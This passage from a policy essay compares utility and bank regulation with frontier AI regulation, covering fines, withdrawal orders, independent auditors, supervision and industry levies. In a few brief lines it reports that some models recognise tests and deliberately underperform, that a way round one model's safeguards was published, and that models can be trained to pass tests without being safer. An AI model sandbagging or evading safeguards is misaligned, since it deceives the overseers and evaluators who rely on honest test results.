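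The European limit is much more serious, though for a fast-growing company it depends a lot on timing. The act bases the maximum on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, and 3 per cent of a year's revenue at that rate is about $170 million. At its rate a year later, 3 per cent is about $2 billion. A fine imposed quickly may therefore have a much lower limit than one imposed later, the reverse of what deterrence requires under Becker's arithmetic.

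Suppose a developer could earn an extra $500 million by skipping a month of safety tests and releasing a model early. A $1 million fine would not deter it, even if the fine were certain. A one-in-five chance of a $2 billion fine after four years has an expected cost of about $290 million in today's money, so the developer would still expect to profit. The chance of that fine would have to be roughly one in three before its expected cost exceeded the gain.

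A developer that breaks these laws may lose customers as well as pay a fine. A bank that hears a developer has lied about safety tests can switch to another model, while a household in London can't switch to another water company. A public finding against a developer could therefore cost it more than the fine, provided its customers care and have an alternative.

The doom-loop argument is weaker for AI than for water. AI developers might also say that a large fine would take money away from safety research, which is not absurd given that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. But a developer can choose to delay a training run or buy fewer chips instead of cutting safety research.

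### Stopping a model

An order to delay a release has an advantage over any fine because the regulator doesn't have to work out what the company gained or wait years for payment. If a month's delay costs the developer $500 million in sales, the developer loses that money straight away, and the loss rises with the value of the product.

Among these enforcers, only the European Commission has an express power to order a frontier model withdrawn. SB 53 provides only for fines. California's attorney general might be able to seek a court order under the state's general law on unlawful business practices, but would first have to convince the court that the law allows it. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let federal officials block a model, but only through a court.

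No frontier AI law in these places requires a licence, either. A water company needs one to operate, so the regulator can attach conditions and, in theory, revoke it. A licence for frontier developers would require the company to show that it was fit to continue. But Thames's case suggests that the threat of revoking it would not deter companies if nobody believed the regulator would do it.

Italy has shown that a regulator can stop an AI service quickly and secure changes to it long before imposing a fine. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and a check on users' ages. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, about 20 months after the order, and OpenAI challenged the fine.

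But few Italian businesses or public services depended on ChatGPT in early 2023. If hospitals, banks and ministries depend on a model, withdrawing it harms them as well as the developer. Special administration solves this problem for water by replacing the people who control a company while it keeps supplying its customers. Governments have no such arrangement for AI developers, so their only options may be to impose a fine that the company can ignore or order a shutdown that would do the country too much harm.

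In February 2026, the American government acted against a developer it relied on. It ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Agencies that depended on the models had up to six months to switch. The order shows that the government was willing to accept some disruption, but it is weak evidence that a government would act against a developer whose model was unsafe but useful. The government was punishing Anthropic for keeping a restriction, and other customers could still buy the models.

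A regulator could block a new model more easily than withdraw one already in use, because customers could keep using the version they had. It could also bar a dangerous model from certain uses, or make the developer restore an earlier version. These orders are less disruptive to the public than a full recall, so developers have more reason to believe a government would issue them.

They would still need limits. A regulator that wrongly delays a safe model deprives people of its benefits and costs the developer money it may never recover. Giving the regulator a short deadline to justify its order, and the developer a fast appeal to a court, would reduce that risk. Governments could also make their threats more believable by testing in advance whether their own services could switch to another model. A ministry that can switch in a week has much less to fear from ordering a withdrawal than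 one that needs six months.

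## Where does the comparison between utilities and AI break down?

Water companies are local monopolies with pipes in the ground, whereas AI developers compete with one another and can sell the same model almost anywhere or keep it to themselves. Some of these differences make it harder for AI regulators to repeat Ofwat's mistakes, but others make it easier.

### Developers can leave

An AI developer can withhold a model from a country if complying with its rules would cost more than the customers there are worth. Thames Water can't relocate to escape a strict regulator because its pipes and customers stay where they are, although its investors can refuse to put in more money.

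Suppose a safety rule would cost a developer £50 million a year wherever it applied. A developer that earns £40 million a year in Britain and £400 million in the EU would do better to leave Britain but stay in the EU and obey the rule. A British regulator acting alone would therefore have less bargaining power than the EU AI Office, and more reason to be lenient with developers. This makes capture more likely in AI than in water, at least in smaller countries.

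So far, developers have held back a minority of their models. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research centre GovAI, covered 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The developers delayed or withheld 11 per cent of them in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK (Figueiredo, 2026). The main regulatory cause was the EU's data protection law, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. But their data end before the European Commission gained the power to fine developers under the act, and the researchers warned that enforcement could create new barriers.

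A regulator can't easily tell why a developer has held a model back. CEPA, a think tank, reported that many European policymakers suspected American companies of delaying products to make a political point, while the companies said they were being prudent. Ofwat had much the same difficulty with water companies' requests for money. However, Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the AI Act may cover even models they never release.

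Governments, too, can take AI models out of service. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide after the American government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and Anthropic could not practically sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality. Two weeks later, Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confined the limited release of a new model to the United States. Britain's water supply doesn't depend on American permission, but British regulators may oversee AI products that a foreign government can remove overnight.

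Competition protects customers, who can leave a developer that treats them badly, but it also gives developers a reason to rush their safety tests. A water company with no rivals doesn't have that reason. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described two companies trying to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. Developers don't always put speed first, though. OpenAI said it would at first limit its Astra model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

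### Disasters with no track record

Rajan and Ballance report in *Regulation is king* that British water companies discharged sewage more than 300,000 times in 2023. Because discharges are so frequent, a regulator can soon see whether a company is improving, as long as monitors are installed.

AI also causes some frequent harms. *New rules?*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute (Davies and Smakman, 2024), cites a survey of 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2 per cent had been victims of AI-generated nude images. Regulators can count such cases much as they count spills. But the frontier AI laws mainly address disasters, such as an attack that kills dozens of people, and past data are a poor guide to those.

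If the chance of such a disaster is 1 per cent a year, there is about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. If the risk is 5 per cent a year, that chance is still about 60 per cent. By the usual 95 per cent standard in statistics, ten years without a disaster would rule out only an annual risk above about 26 per cent. These calculations assume the risk stays the same, which is unlikely when the models keep getting more capable.

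Relying on company data is therefore more dangerous in AI than in utilities. Contaminated shellfish helped to expose Southern Water, but there may be no such evidence that an AI developer has misjudged a catastrophic risk until the catastrophe happens. Fining the developer afterwards would achieve little, because the damage could far exceed what it owns.

The collapse of the energy suppliers is a closer precedent for AI than sewage is. Ofgem could learn little from how suppliers had coped with cheap gas, because the danger was a sudden rise in prices that would hit many of them at once. But it could have asked each supplier to show what would happen if wholesale prices tripled. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that governments can base policy on modelling, prediction and historical experience as well as on harm that has already occurred. Reports of near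 misses would also help, because near misses are more common than disasters, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to report most of them.

### Models change faster than rules

Ofwat's five-year price review cycle was too short for an industry whose water mains can last 120 years. Rajan and Ballance argue that such cycles encourage short-term decisions about long-lived assets. (Ballance works for Cadent, a gas network company, so has an interest in how Britain sets price controls.)

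The same five years would be far too long in AI. If a regulator took four years to investigate an AI model, as Ofwat did with some sewage works, a finding published today would be about the first version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

Rules can go out of date as quickly as findings. Ball points out that developers adjust their models almost weekly, and that a threshold meant for today's most advanced models will soon apply to smaller firms that may struggle to comply. Ball suggests regulating the firm rather than individual models, including its research practices and the models it uses internally. Water law already does some of this. Ofwat licenses companies, while the Environment Agency issues permits for particular sites.

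*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) found that nearly every major AI regulation, in force or in draft, assumed that models improve mainly because developers train them with more computing power and data. If developers find other ways to improve models, a dangerous one could stay below a threshold based on computing power. Ofwat made a comparable assumption when it used past spending to estimate what companies would need. The weakness of Ofwat's assumption took decades to become obvious, whereas the AI assumption was in doubt before some of the laws had taken effect.

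AI changes faster than utilities do. This worsens the information asymmetry between companies and regulators and makes slow punishment less useful, but it also makes faults easier to repair. Thames Water couldn't replace all its old mains in a decade even if it had the money, while OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent's security flaws within one business day. An AI regulator that spots a fault early can reasonably insist on a quick repair.

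### No prices to set

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists features that frontier AI laws tend to share, such as published safety frameworks (often redacted), risk assessments and protection of models from theft. None of these involves deciding what a developer may charge or invest.

The problem of the company that needs either £80 million or £100 million therefore doesn't arise. An AI regulator can't overpay a developer or leave it short of money for maintenance, and ministers can't press the regulator to hold down chatbot prices before an election. A developer also has less to gain from a friendly regulator than a water company does, because it has no allowed return for the regulator to raise.

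However, while Ofwat can now claw back money for water mains that a company doesn't replace, no AI body can fund £200 million of safety research and recover the money if a developer doesn't do it. An AI regulator has to judge developers by their results instead, so it depends more on having good tests.

This difference could shrink if one developer came to dominate the market. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts instead that several providers will sell AI at close to commodity prices. If that is right, price controls would be pointless. But Davies and Smakman note that a few American companies control most of the computing power and data infrastructure that AI needs. If governments had to cap the price of access to a dominant model, Ofwat's price reviews would become much more relevant.

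### Secrets that regulators may have to keep

Publishing details of a sewage spill embarrasses the company but doesn't help anyone cause another, whereas publishing an AI discovery can be dangerous. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The statement did not name the algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

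They had a good reason for this. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described in detail an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so other researchers could study them without putting the public at risk. But the December discoveries affect cryptography that people rely on now. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, but publishing the methods could create one.

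Secrecy still did harm. On 30 November Anthropic had published a different, theoretical attack on the standards meant to replace today's encryption. Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, called for a faster move to those standards, citing AI companies' discoveries, which it did not describe. It also joined two other agencies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), these messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the danger, and the price of Bitcoin plunged.

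*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The public therefore did not have to rely entirely on the companies' word. But the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and when asked who had made it, Whitehouse referred the question to the NSA. A government without such a partner would probably have had to wait for the public warnings.

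Anthropic and OpenAI also said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't check this without the dates. The public knows that Southern Water was slow to tell Ofwat about its internal investigation only because Ofwat published the dates.

Secrecy makes the public more likely to have to accept companies' claims, and it makes regulatory capture harder to detect. If officials and developers decide in private what to disclose, outsiders can't tell whether the decision protects the public or the companies. Nothing suggests that officials or developers abused the arrangement in this case. But a regulator that often has to keep such secrets will need someone independent, with security clearance, to check its decisions.

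### Are other industries closer models?

Many researchers would rather compare AI with medicines, aviation, nuclear power or finance. In these industries a company can profit from a product or activity that might do enormous harm, which is closer to the problem of frontier AI than monopoly pricing of water is. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) notes that aviation, medicines and financial auditing all require checks independent of the company.

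| Industry | What it shares with frontier AI | What AI regulators might borrow | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Companies want to sell before all the harms are known | Testing before sale and monitoring afterwards | A drug has a stated use, while a general-purpose model has thousands |
| Aviation | Rare failures can kill many people | Approval of designs and reporting of near misses | A certified aircraft does not change every week |
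| Nuclear power | A few large operators could cause a catastrophe | A duty to show that risks are below a set limit | Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail much better than how often a model will misbehave |
| Banking | Firms can get into trouble together | Stress tests and safety margins | Banks measure losses in money, but AI risks have no common unit |

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the American regulators of aviation, medicines and nuclear power as models for approving AI before release. The aviation regulator certifies an aircraft's design and, separately, the manufacture of copies. For AI, checking the design would matter more, because copies of a model are identical and cost almost nothing to make.

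Nuclear regulation puts the burden of proof on the operator. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals to make AI developers show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have done the reverse, requiring officials to prove the danger in court. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) presents the nuclear comparison as appealing because training a frontier model takes huge, expensive and visible facilities, so governments can concentrate on the five to ten largest companies.

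The case for banking rests on risks that build up across a whole industry. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that a trick for getting round one developer's safeguards might work on other developers' models before any of them could respond. Mehta proposes that riskier models should need more testing and tighter controls, much as banks with riskier assets must hold more capital. One of the proposed measures adds up the hours that experts have spent attacking a model:

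weighted hours = hours × independence × access

The access weight is 1 for testers who can examine the whole model and 0.2 for those who can only use it as a customer would. A thousand hours of testing by fully independent experts would therefore count as 1,000 with full access but 200 with customer-level access. Mehta calls the weights placeholders, but weighting hours by access is sensible because it would stop a developer from presenting months of shallow testing as thorough.

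These comparisons also have limits. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) warns that AI abilities change quickly, and that people disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about the goal of a clinical trial. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rated the US Food and Drug Administration the most accountable of the regimes it examined. Yet the agency had not authorised any medical device that used generative AI, perhaps because it lacked the tools to evaluate one.

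Strict oversight of medicines also came late. American law required approval before sale only after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recounts. Aviation was partly an exception. Industry leaders championed the American law of 1926 because they thought planes would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. AI developers might come to the same view if they start to lose customers because of distrust.

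An AI regulator can learn more from these industries than from water about what to test and who should bear the burden of proof, but water shows more clearly how a regulator with plenty of legal power can still depend on the companies it regulates for thirty years.

### Is it too early for firm rules?

Some people accept that AI needs oversight but think the science of testing models is too immature for binding standards. The EU AI Act requires makers of the riskiest models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) questions what that state of the art is and notes that no test of biosecurity risk is generally accepted. Some models can also recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it.

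A rule based on a poor test can do harm. An AI developer could train a model to pass an official test without making it any safer, much as Southern Water looked after its treated water but let its storm tanks overflow. A pass mark can also become useless within months, given how quickly the British institute's test networks became too easy for models.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting for strong evidence can lead governments to neglect some risks altogether. They point to debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when calls for more evidence delayed regulation and protected the industries. They argue that the first rules should make the risks easier to identify and study. Davies and Smakman add that British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions developed gradually, so the government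 could set up an AI regulator now and adjust its powers as evidence comes in.

Storm overflows support this reply, because companies could be required to fit monitors before anyone agreed on an acceptable number of spills. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to keep full records of their tests, report near misses and give outside testers proper access, all before anyone agrees on a pass mark.

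Ofwat's experience with business plans showed that collecting evidence is not enough. A regulator that finds something alarming also needs the power to act on its own judgement when there is no agreed limit to enforce. Immature science is a good reason not to write fixed test scores into law, but a weak reason not to make developers test their models and disclose the results.

### Which failures carry over?

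Of the problems with utility regulation, reliance on company data applies most strongly to AI. Anyone can sample a river to check on a water company, but AI developers are harder to check from outside. The worst AI harms may give no outside warning, some of the most capable models are never released, and secrecy limits who can verify what a developer says.

Information asymmetry also applies strongly to AI, but in a different form. Unlike utility regulators, AI regulators don't need to know a company's true costs, and they can test a model directly if they have access to it. Their knowledge goes out of date much faster, though, and they may know almost nothing about unreleased models.

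The risk of regulatory capture partly applies to AI. Developers have no prices to negotiate with a regulator, so they have less to gain from the favours Stigler described. But they can threaten to withhold their models, and governments want AI for growth and security. Researchers cited by Tran and colleagues also consider AI regulation vulnerable to information capture. An AI regulator is therefore more likely to become dependent on developers than to be bribed by them.

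The problem of slow and weak punishment also applies only partly to AI. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models because the American government had ordered it to restrict access. This happened two days after someone published a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The order was far too broad to be a good example of regulation, but it shows that a government can act against an AI developer within days. The American fines are small because legislators set them that way, and legislators could raise them without waiting for better science.

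## Which regulatory designs have worked?

Some regulatory designs have reduced at least one of the four failures, but no regulator has avoided all four. One design has strong support from a randomised experiment in India. The evidence for the others is weaker, consisting of a good track record or surveys that asked bankers to judge the rules they work under.

### How 58 people oversee drinking water

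Water companies test their own drinking water, as they do their treated sewage. In a typical year more than 99.9 per cent of the drinking water tests meet the legal standard, yet few people suspect the companies of faking the results. The Independent Water Commission counted the Drinking Water Inspectorate's work among the notable successes of water regulation.

The inspectorate's 58 staff could never do all this testing themselves. They depend on rules that leave the companies little control over the evidence:

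- Regulations set the number of samples, which rises with the number of people a company serves.
- Companies sample at treatment works, at storage reservoirs and at customers' taps, and have to pick the taps at random.
- Accredited laboratories test the samples, and companies regularly send the inspectorate the results.
- Companies must quickly report any event that is likely to affect water quality, even if no sample has failed.
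- Inspectors audit the companies. They can order improvements, and can prosecute a company that supplies water unfit to drink.

Sampling from randomly chosen taps makes cheating much harder. Southern Water's staff could make sure an outlet was empty because they controlled it and knew when the sampler was coming, but nobody at a treatment works controls a kitchen tap several miles away. Customers also complain about brown or foul-smelling water, and doctors report infections to the health authorities, so a company that hid a bad result would always risk being contradicted by someone outside it.

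The inspectorate is part of the environment department, so a regulator can apparently do well inside a ministry. But its head, the Chief Inspector, holds a post created by law and reports directly to ministers on enforcement. To keep this independence after the merger, the commission proposed that the new regulator's board be unable to overrule the Chief Inspector on drinking water safety. The AI Security Institute is also inside a government department, but no law protects its head's judgement.

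Two recent failures qualify the praise. In May 2024 the parasite cryptosporidium got into the water around Brixham in Devon and made more than 100 people ill. South West Water's tests found it only after people had fallen sick. In late 2025 a treatment works in Kent failed, and about 24,000 homes and businesses in and around Tunbridge Wells had no water or unsafe water for up to two weeks. The inspectorate told MPs that the works had shown signs of trouble for weeks beforehand.

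A test for lead can't show that a treatment plant is about to break down, so a company can have excellent test results and still be badly prepared. The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee wanted drinking water regulation to become "more interventionist", with better standards for companies' emergency response and more power to deal with poor crisis planning.

No AI law has copied the whole system, and none could yet, because there are no agreed tests for showing that a model is safe. But an AI regulator could easily adopt two of its rules, by examining a random sample of a developer's records and requiring developers to report near misses as well as actual harm.

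### Auditors who don't work for the polluter

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed the right degrees and a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

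In practice, a factory could shop around for a lenient auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with Gujarat's pollution regulator. It covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system, which changed four things:

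1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges went back without warning and repeated a random 20 per cent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so the average was still 45,000.

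The other factories kept the old system. Towards the end, the colleges repeated measurements at a sample of these factories too, without telling the auditors that they might. The results for particulates (dust and soot) show that the old system worked badly.

| Particulate readings under the old system | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 93% | 41% |
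| Just within it (75 to 100 per cent of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

Auditors seem to have made up figures just below the limit, which would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

The new system cut these false passes by about 80 per cent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors. But some cheating continued. Under the new system, auditors still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just within the limit, while only 14 per cent of the repeat measurements fell there.

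About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at factories under the new system than at the others. The clearest fall was in water pollution, and most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance.

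That pattern makes sense because Gujarat's regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to fear from an honest report. The threat was real, as the regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about one factory in ten in the year before the experiment. Honest audits would probably have done much less for the environment if nobody had acted on them.

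The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they hadn't randomised its timing. The average fall in pollution depends partly on a few very dirty factories, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when they capped the most extreme readings.

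Still, this evidence is much better than the evidence for any other design here, and Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015. No frontier AI law has adopted it. The EU's code of practice asks for independent evaluators but lets the developer pick them, which is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one.

A version for AI would not be expensive. If ten developers each released three models a year and a thorough outside evaluation cost £2 million, a central fund would need £60 million a year, plus £12 million to repeat a fifth of the evaluations. The repeat tests would also be more reliable than in Gujarat, because a second team could test an exact copy of the same model, whereas a factory's emissions change from week to week.

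The main obstacle is a shortage of testers. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly. If there are only three to choose from, a developer can stay on good terms with all of them. Some testers also depend on developers for early access or funding, and a central fund would have to replace that funding.

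### More inspectors, paid for by the companies

The Environment Agency used to visit sewage works rarely but now inspects them much more often. Hardy (2025), in *Water Company Performance Reports*, told Parliament that the agency had quadrupled its inspection capacity and completed more than 4,000 inspections in the year to March 2025. It then raised its target to 10,000 a year. Water companies pay for this work through permit charges and a new levy that covers the cost of enforcement. The agency set its water quality charges at £149 million for 2025-26.

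An inspector can see things that no sample of treated water would reveal. A board that kept half the sewage out of Southern's Eastchurch works was at the inlet for years, and anyone who looked there could have found it. Intermittent faults are harder to catch. If a works breaches its limit on one day in five, one surprise visit has a 20 per cent chance of finding a breach, and three have a 49 per cent chance. If the company knows the dates in advance, the chance may be close to zero however many visits there are.

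The effect of the inspections is still unclear. Hardy reported a record 87 investigations into water companies since the 2024 election, but didn't say how many inspections had found a breach. Serious pollution incidents rose from 47 in 2023 to 75 in 2024. Some of the rise may be because inspectors found incidents that would once have gone unnoticed, but the companies may also have got worse.

An agency can meet a target for the number of inspections by making short visits to easy sites. Even 10,000 visits a year would not cover all of England's roughly 14,000 storm overflows. The agency would do better to inspect sites where the companies' figures look odd, and to publish how many serious faults its inspectors found before the company reported them.

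Charging companies for inspections protects the inspections from cuts like those that more than halved the Environment Agency's grants in the decade to 2020. The Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee also wanted clear standards for how often inspectors should visit, which would make it harder for a later government to let inspections lapse.

In AI, the British institute's tests come closest to inspection, but developers have to invite it to run them. The EU AI Office can examine a model without an invitation, but no frontier AI law sets a minimum number of inspections or makes developers pay for them.

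### Bank supervision after the financial crisis

The supervisory approach proposed for water comes largely from banking. Cunliffe was a deputy governor of the Bank of England before leading the water review, and the commission's plan has much in common with how the Bank now supervises lenders.

Before the crash of 2007-08, British bank regulation was light and largely informal. Davies and Smakman recount that the regulator of the time, the Financial Services Authority, got a reputation for ticking boxes. The government abolished it in 2013 and divided its work. The Financial Conduct Authority now oversees how banks treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, judges whether they are sound. The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisors follow each large bank closely and can demand changes before the bank breaks a rule.

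The Bank also runs regular stress tests. Its officials invent a severe but plausible crisis, such as a deep recession with a crash in house prices, and work out whether each large bank would survive it. If a bank looks too weak, officials can make it hold more capital. The banks supply much of the data, but officials choose the crisis, which limits the banks' ability to arrange a flattering result.

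*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, found that more closely supervised US banks made less risky loans and had steadier earnings, without growing more slowly or making less profit. The Federal Reserve supervises banks through 12 districts, and the largest banks in each district get the most attention. A bank that ranks near the top in one district might rank well down the list in another, so the economists could compare similar banks that received different amounts of supervision.

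Silicon Valley Bank shows that supervision isn't enough unless supervisors make firms fix their problems. The bank failed in March 2023 after customers rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had been slow to see how vulnerable the bank was, and had not pushed hard enough for fixes once they did see problems. When it collapsed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. The supervisors had much of the information they needed while the bank still had time to fix its problems, but they didn't force it to.

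An AI supervisor could easily likewise spend a year discussing a weakness in a developer's safeguards, and record it in several letters, while the developer releases two more models. Setting a deadline for fixing each serious finding, with an automatic consequence for missing it, would help.

Davies and Smakman suggest that AI may need something like stress tests, because many businesses could come to depend on the same few models. The British institute's simulated company networks are already a little like stress tests, since the institute designs the attack scenario itself. But no frontier AI law requires developers to pass such a test or assigns each developer a permanent team of supervisors.

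### Making named managers answerable

After the crash, many people were angry that banks had paid fines while hardly any senior bankers suffered a penalty. Under rules that began in March 2016, a British bank must give each senior manager a written statement of their responsibilities. Before approving someone for one of the most senior jobs, the regulators check their honesty, competence and finances. If the bank breaks the rules in a manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it, the regulators can fine the manager or ban them from the industry.

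Managers remain responsible for their past decisions after they change jobs, so the rules can still apply to people who left too early to be affected by a late fine on the company.

The rules seem to have changed how banks behave, but the evidence is weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the rules were having a positive effect on individual behaviour. Firms may have been reluctant to tell their regulator anything else, and they may have been describing more careful record-keeping rather than more careful banking.

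Punishments have been rare and fairly small. The regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. TSB's botched computer upgrade that year locked many customers out of their accounts, and the regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. They fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023, five years after the upgrade. In 2025 the government said it wanted to halve the regime's overall burden.

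The Independent Water Commission proposed a similar regime for water companies. For AI, a law could require a developer to name the person who approves each release and list the test results that person saw. Someone who has to sign for a decision is more likely to ask what the tests left out. The company would also find it harder to claim later that a problem was missed because responsibility was split between teams.

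Such a rule might also produce a scapegoat, especially if the named person had no real power to stop a release. A British regulator could bar someone from running an AI company's London office, but it would have little power over an executive in San Francisco. The EU's code of practice takes a first step by asking developers to set out who is responsible for managing serious risks, but neither the code nor the American laws make a named manager personally liable for failing to manage those risks.

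### Industry levies and freedom over pay

Good supervisors and inspectors cost money, and governments have so far provided much less of it for AI than for other industries. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) gives the size of several British regulators in 2022.

| Regulator | Annual budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Ofgem | £142m | 1,187 |
| Civil Aviation Authority | £140m | 1,270 |
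| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | £120m | 1,177 |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation | £90m | 671 |

By then, the government had committed £100 million over 18 months to the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, or about £67 million a year. That was generous for a new research body, but less than the budget of the nuclear regulator, which deals with a far smaller range of products.

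A levy on the industry can close such a gap without competing with hospitals and schools for tax revenue, and it need not be large. A levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue would raise about $68 million a year from Anthropic alone, at the company's rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Funding doesn't help a regulator much if it can't pay enough to hire the people it needs. The Drinking Water Inspectorate recovers all its costs from the water companies but still has to follow civil service pay rules. Britain's financial regulators charge a levy and also set their own pay, and the water commission wanted the new water regulator to have the same freedom. An AI regulator needs that freedom even more, given the salaries AI developers pay.

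Industry funding can also give companies influence over their regulator. The medicines regulator gets most of its money from drug company fees, and people interviewed by Davies and Smakman thought this gave the companies leverage, including to press for faster reviews. The risk is greatest when companies pay for each decision and can take their applications elsewhere. A compulsory levy, with a formula set in law, largely avoids this risk. Neither the regulator's budget nor its staff's bonuses should depend on how many products it approves.

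The EU's budget funds the EU AI Office, and taxpayers fund the British institute. The European Commission has a precedent for charging AI companies, because under a different law it charges very large online platforms for supervising them. Meta and TikTok challenged that fee, and in 2025 an EU court ruled that the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set it. The platforms still had to pay while the Commission corrected the mistake. New York's new AI office will be part of a financial services department that already charges banks and insurers for its costs.

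### Licensed verifiers and mandatory audits

Several proposals for AI combine these designs in new ways. Under Ball's plan, developers would join licensed private bodies in return for protection from some lawsuits, and the bodies would have to confirm that each developer had met "a heightened standard of care". Ball suggests that safeguards for frontier AI might include checking training data for security holes, monitoring for illicit requests, and publishing information about a model's risks. Private bodies could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might break competition law if they shared it directly.

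Letting the developer choose its own verifier is a problem. Gujarat also licensed its auditors and could strike them off for lying, but they still lied because factories chose and paid them and nobody repeated their measurements. Licensing is therefore a weak safeguard unless the government regularly checks the verifiers' work.

The government could keep verifiers competing without letting developers shop around by licensing five verifiers, assigning them to developers at random, and having a second team repeat some of their tests. Verifiers would compete to be accurate, since the least accurate would earn less and eventually lose their licences. However, developers have less reason to volunteer for a scheme if they can't choose their verifier, so the government would probably have to make it compulsory or offer them more in return.

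California considered a bill similar to Ball's proposal, SB 813, in 2025, but it stalled that year. Legislators also removed a requirement for yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, from SB 53 before passing it. Europe already requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms, but the platforms hire the auditors.

Experience in finance suggests that audits may be less reliable when companies buy their own. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of America's financial regulator backed a rule requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but it didn't become law.

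The Ada Lovelace Institute also favours audits before an AI system goes into use, and points out that none of the industries it examined, which included food, aviation and nuclear power, treats voluntary standards as enough. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks AI developers should write their own rules, though it doesn't show which binding rules work best. Davies and Smakman looked at medicines, finance and carbon emissions in more detail, and four of their lessons bear directly on the designs above:

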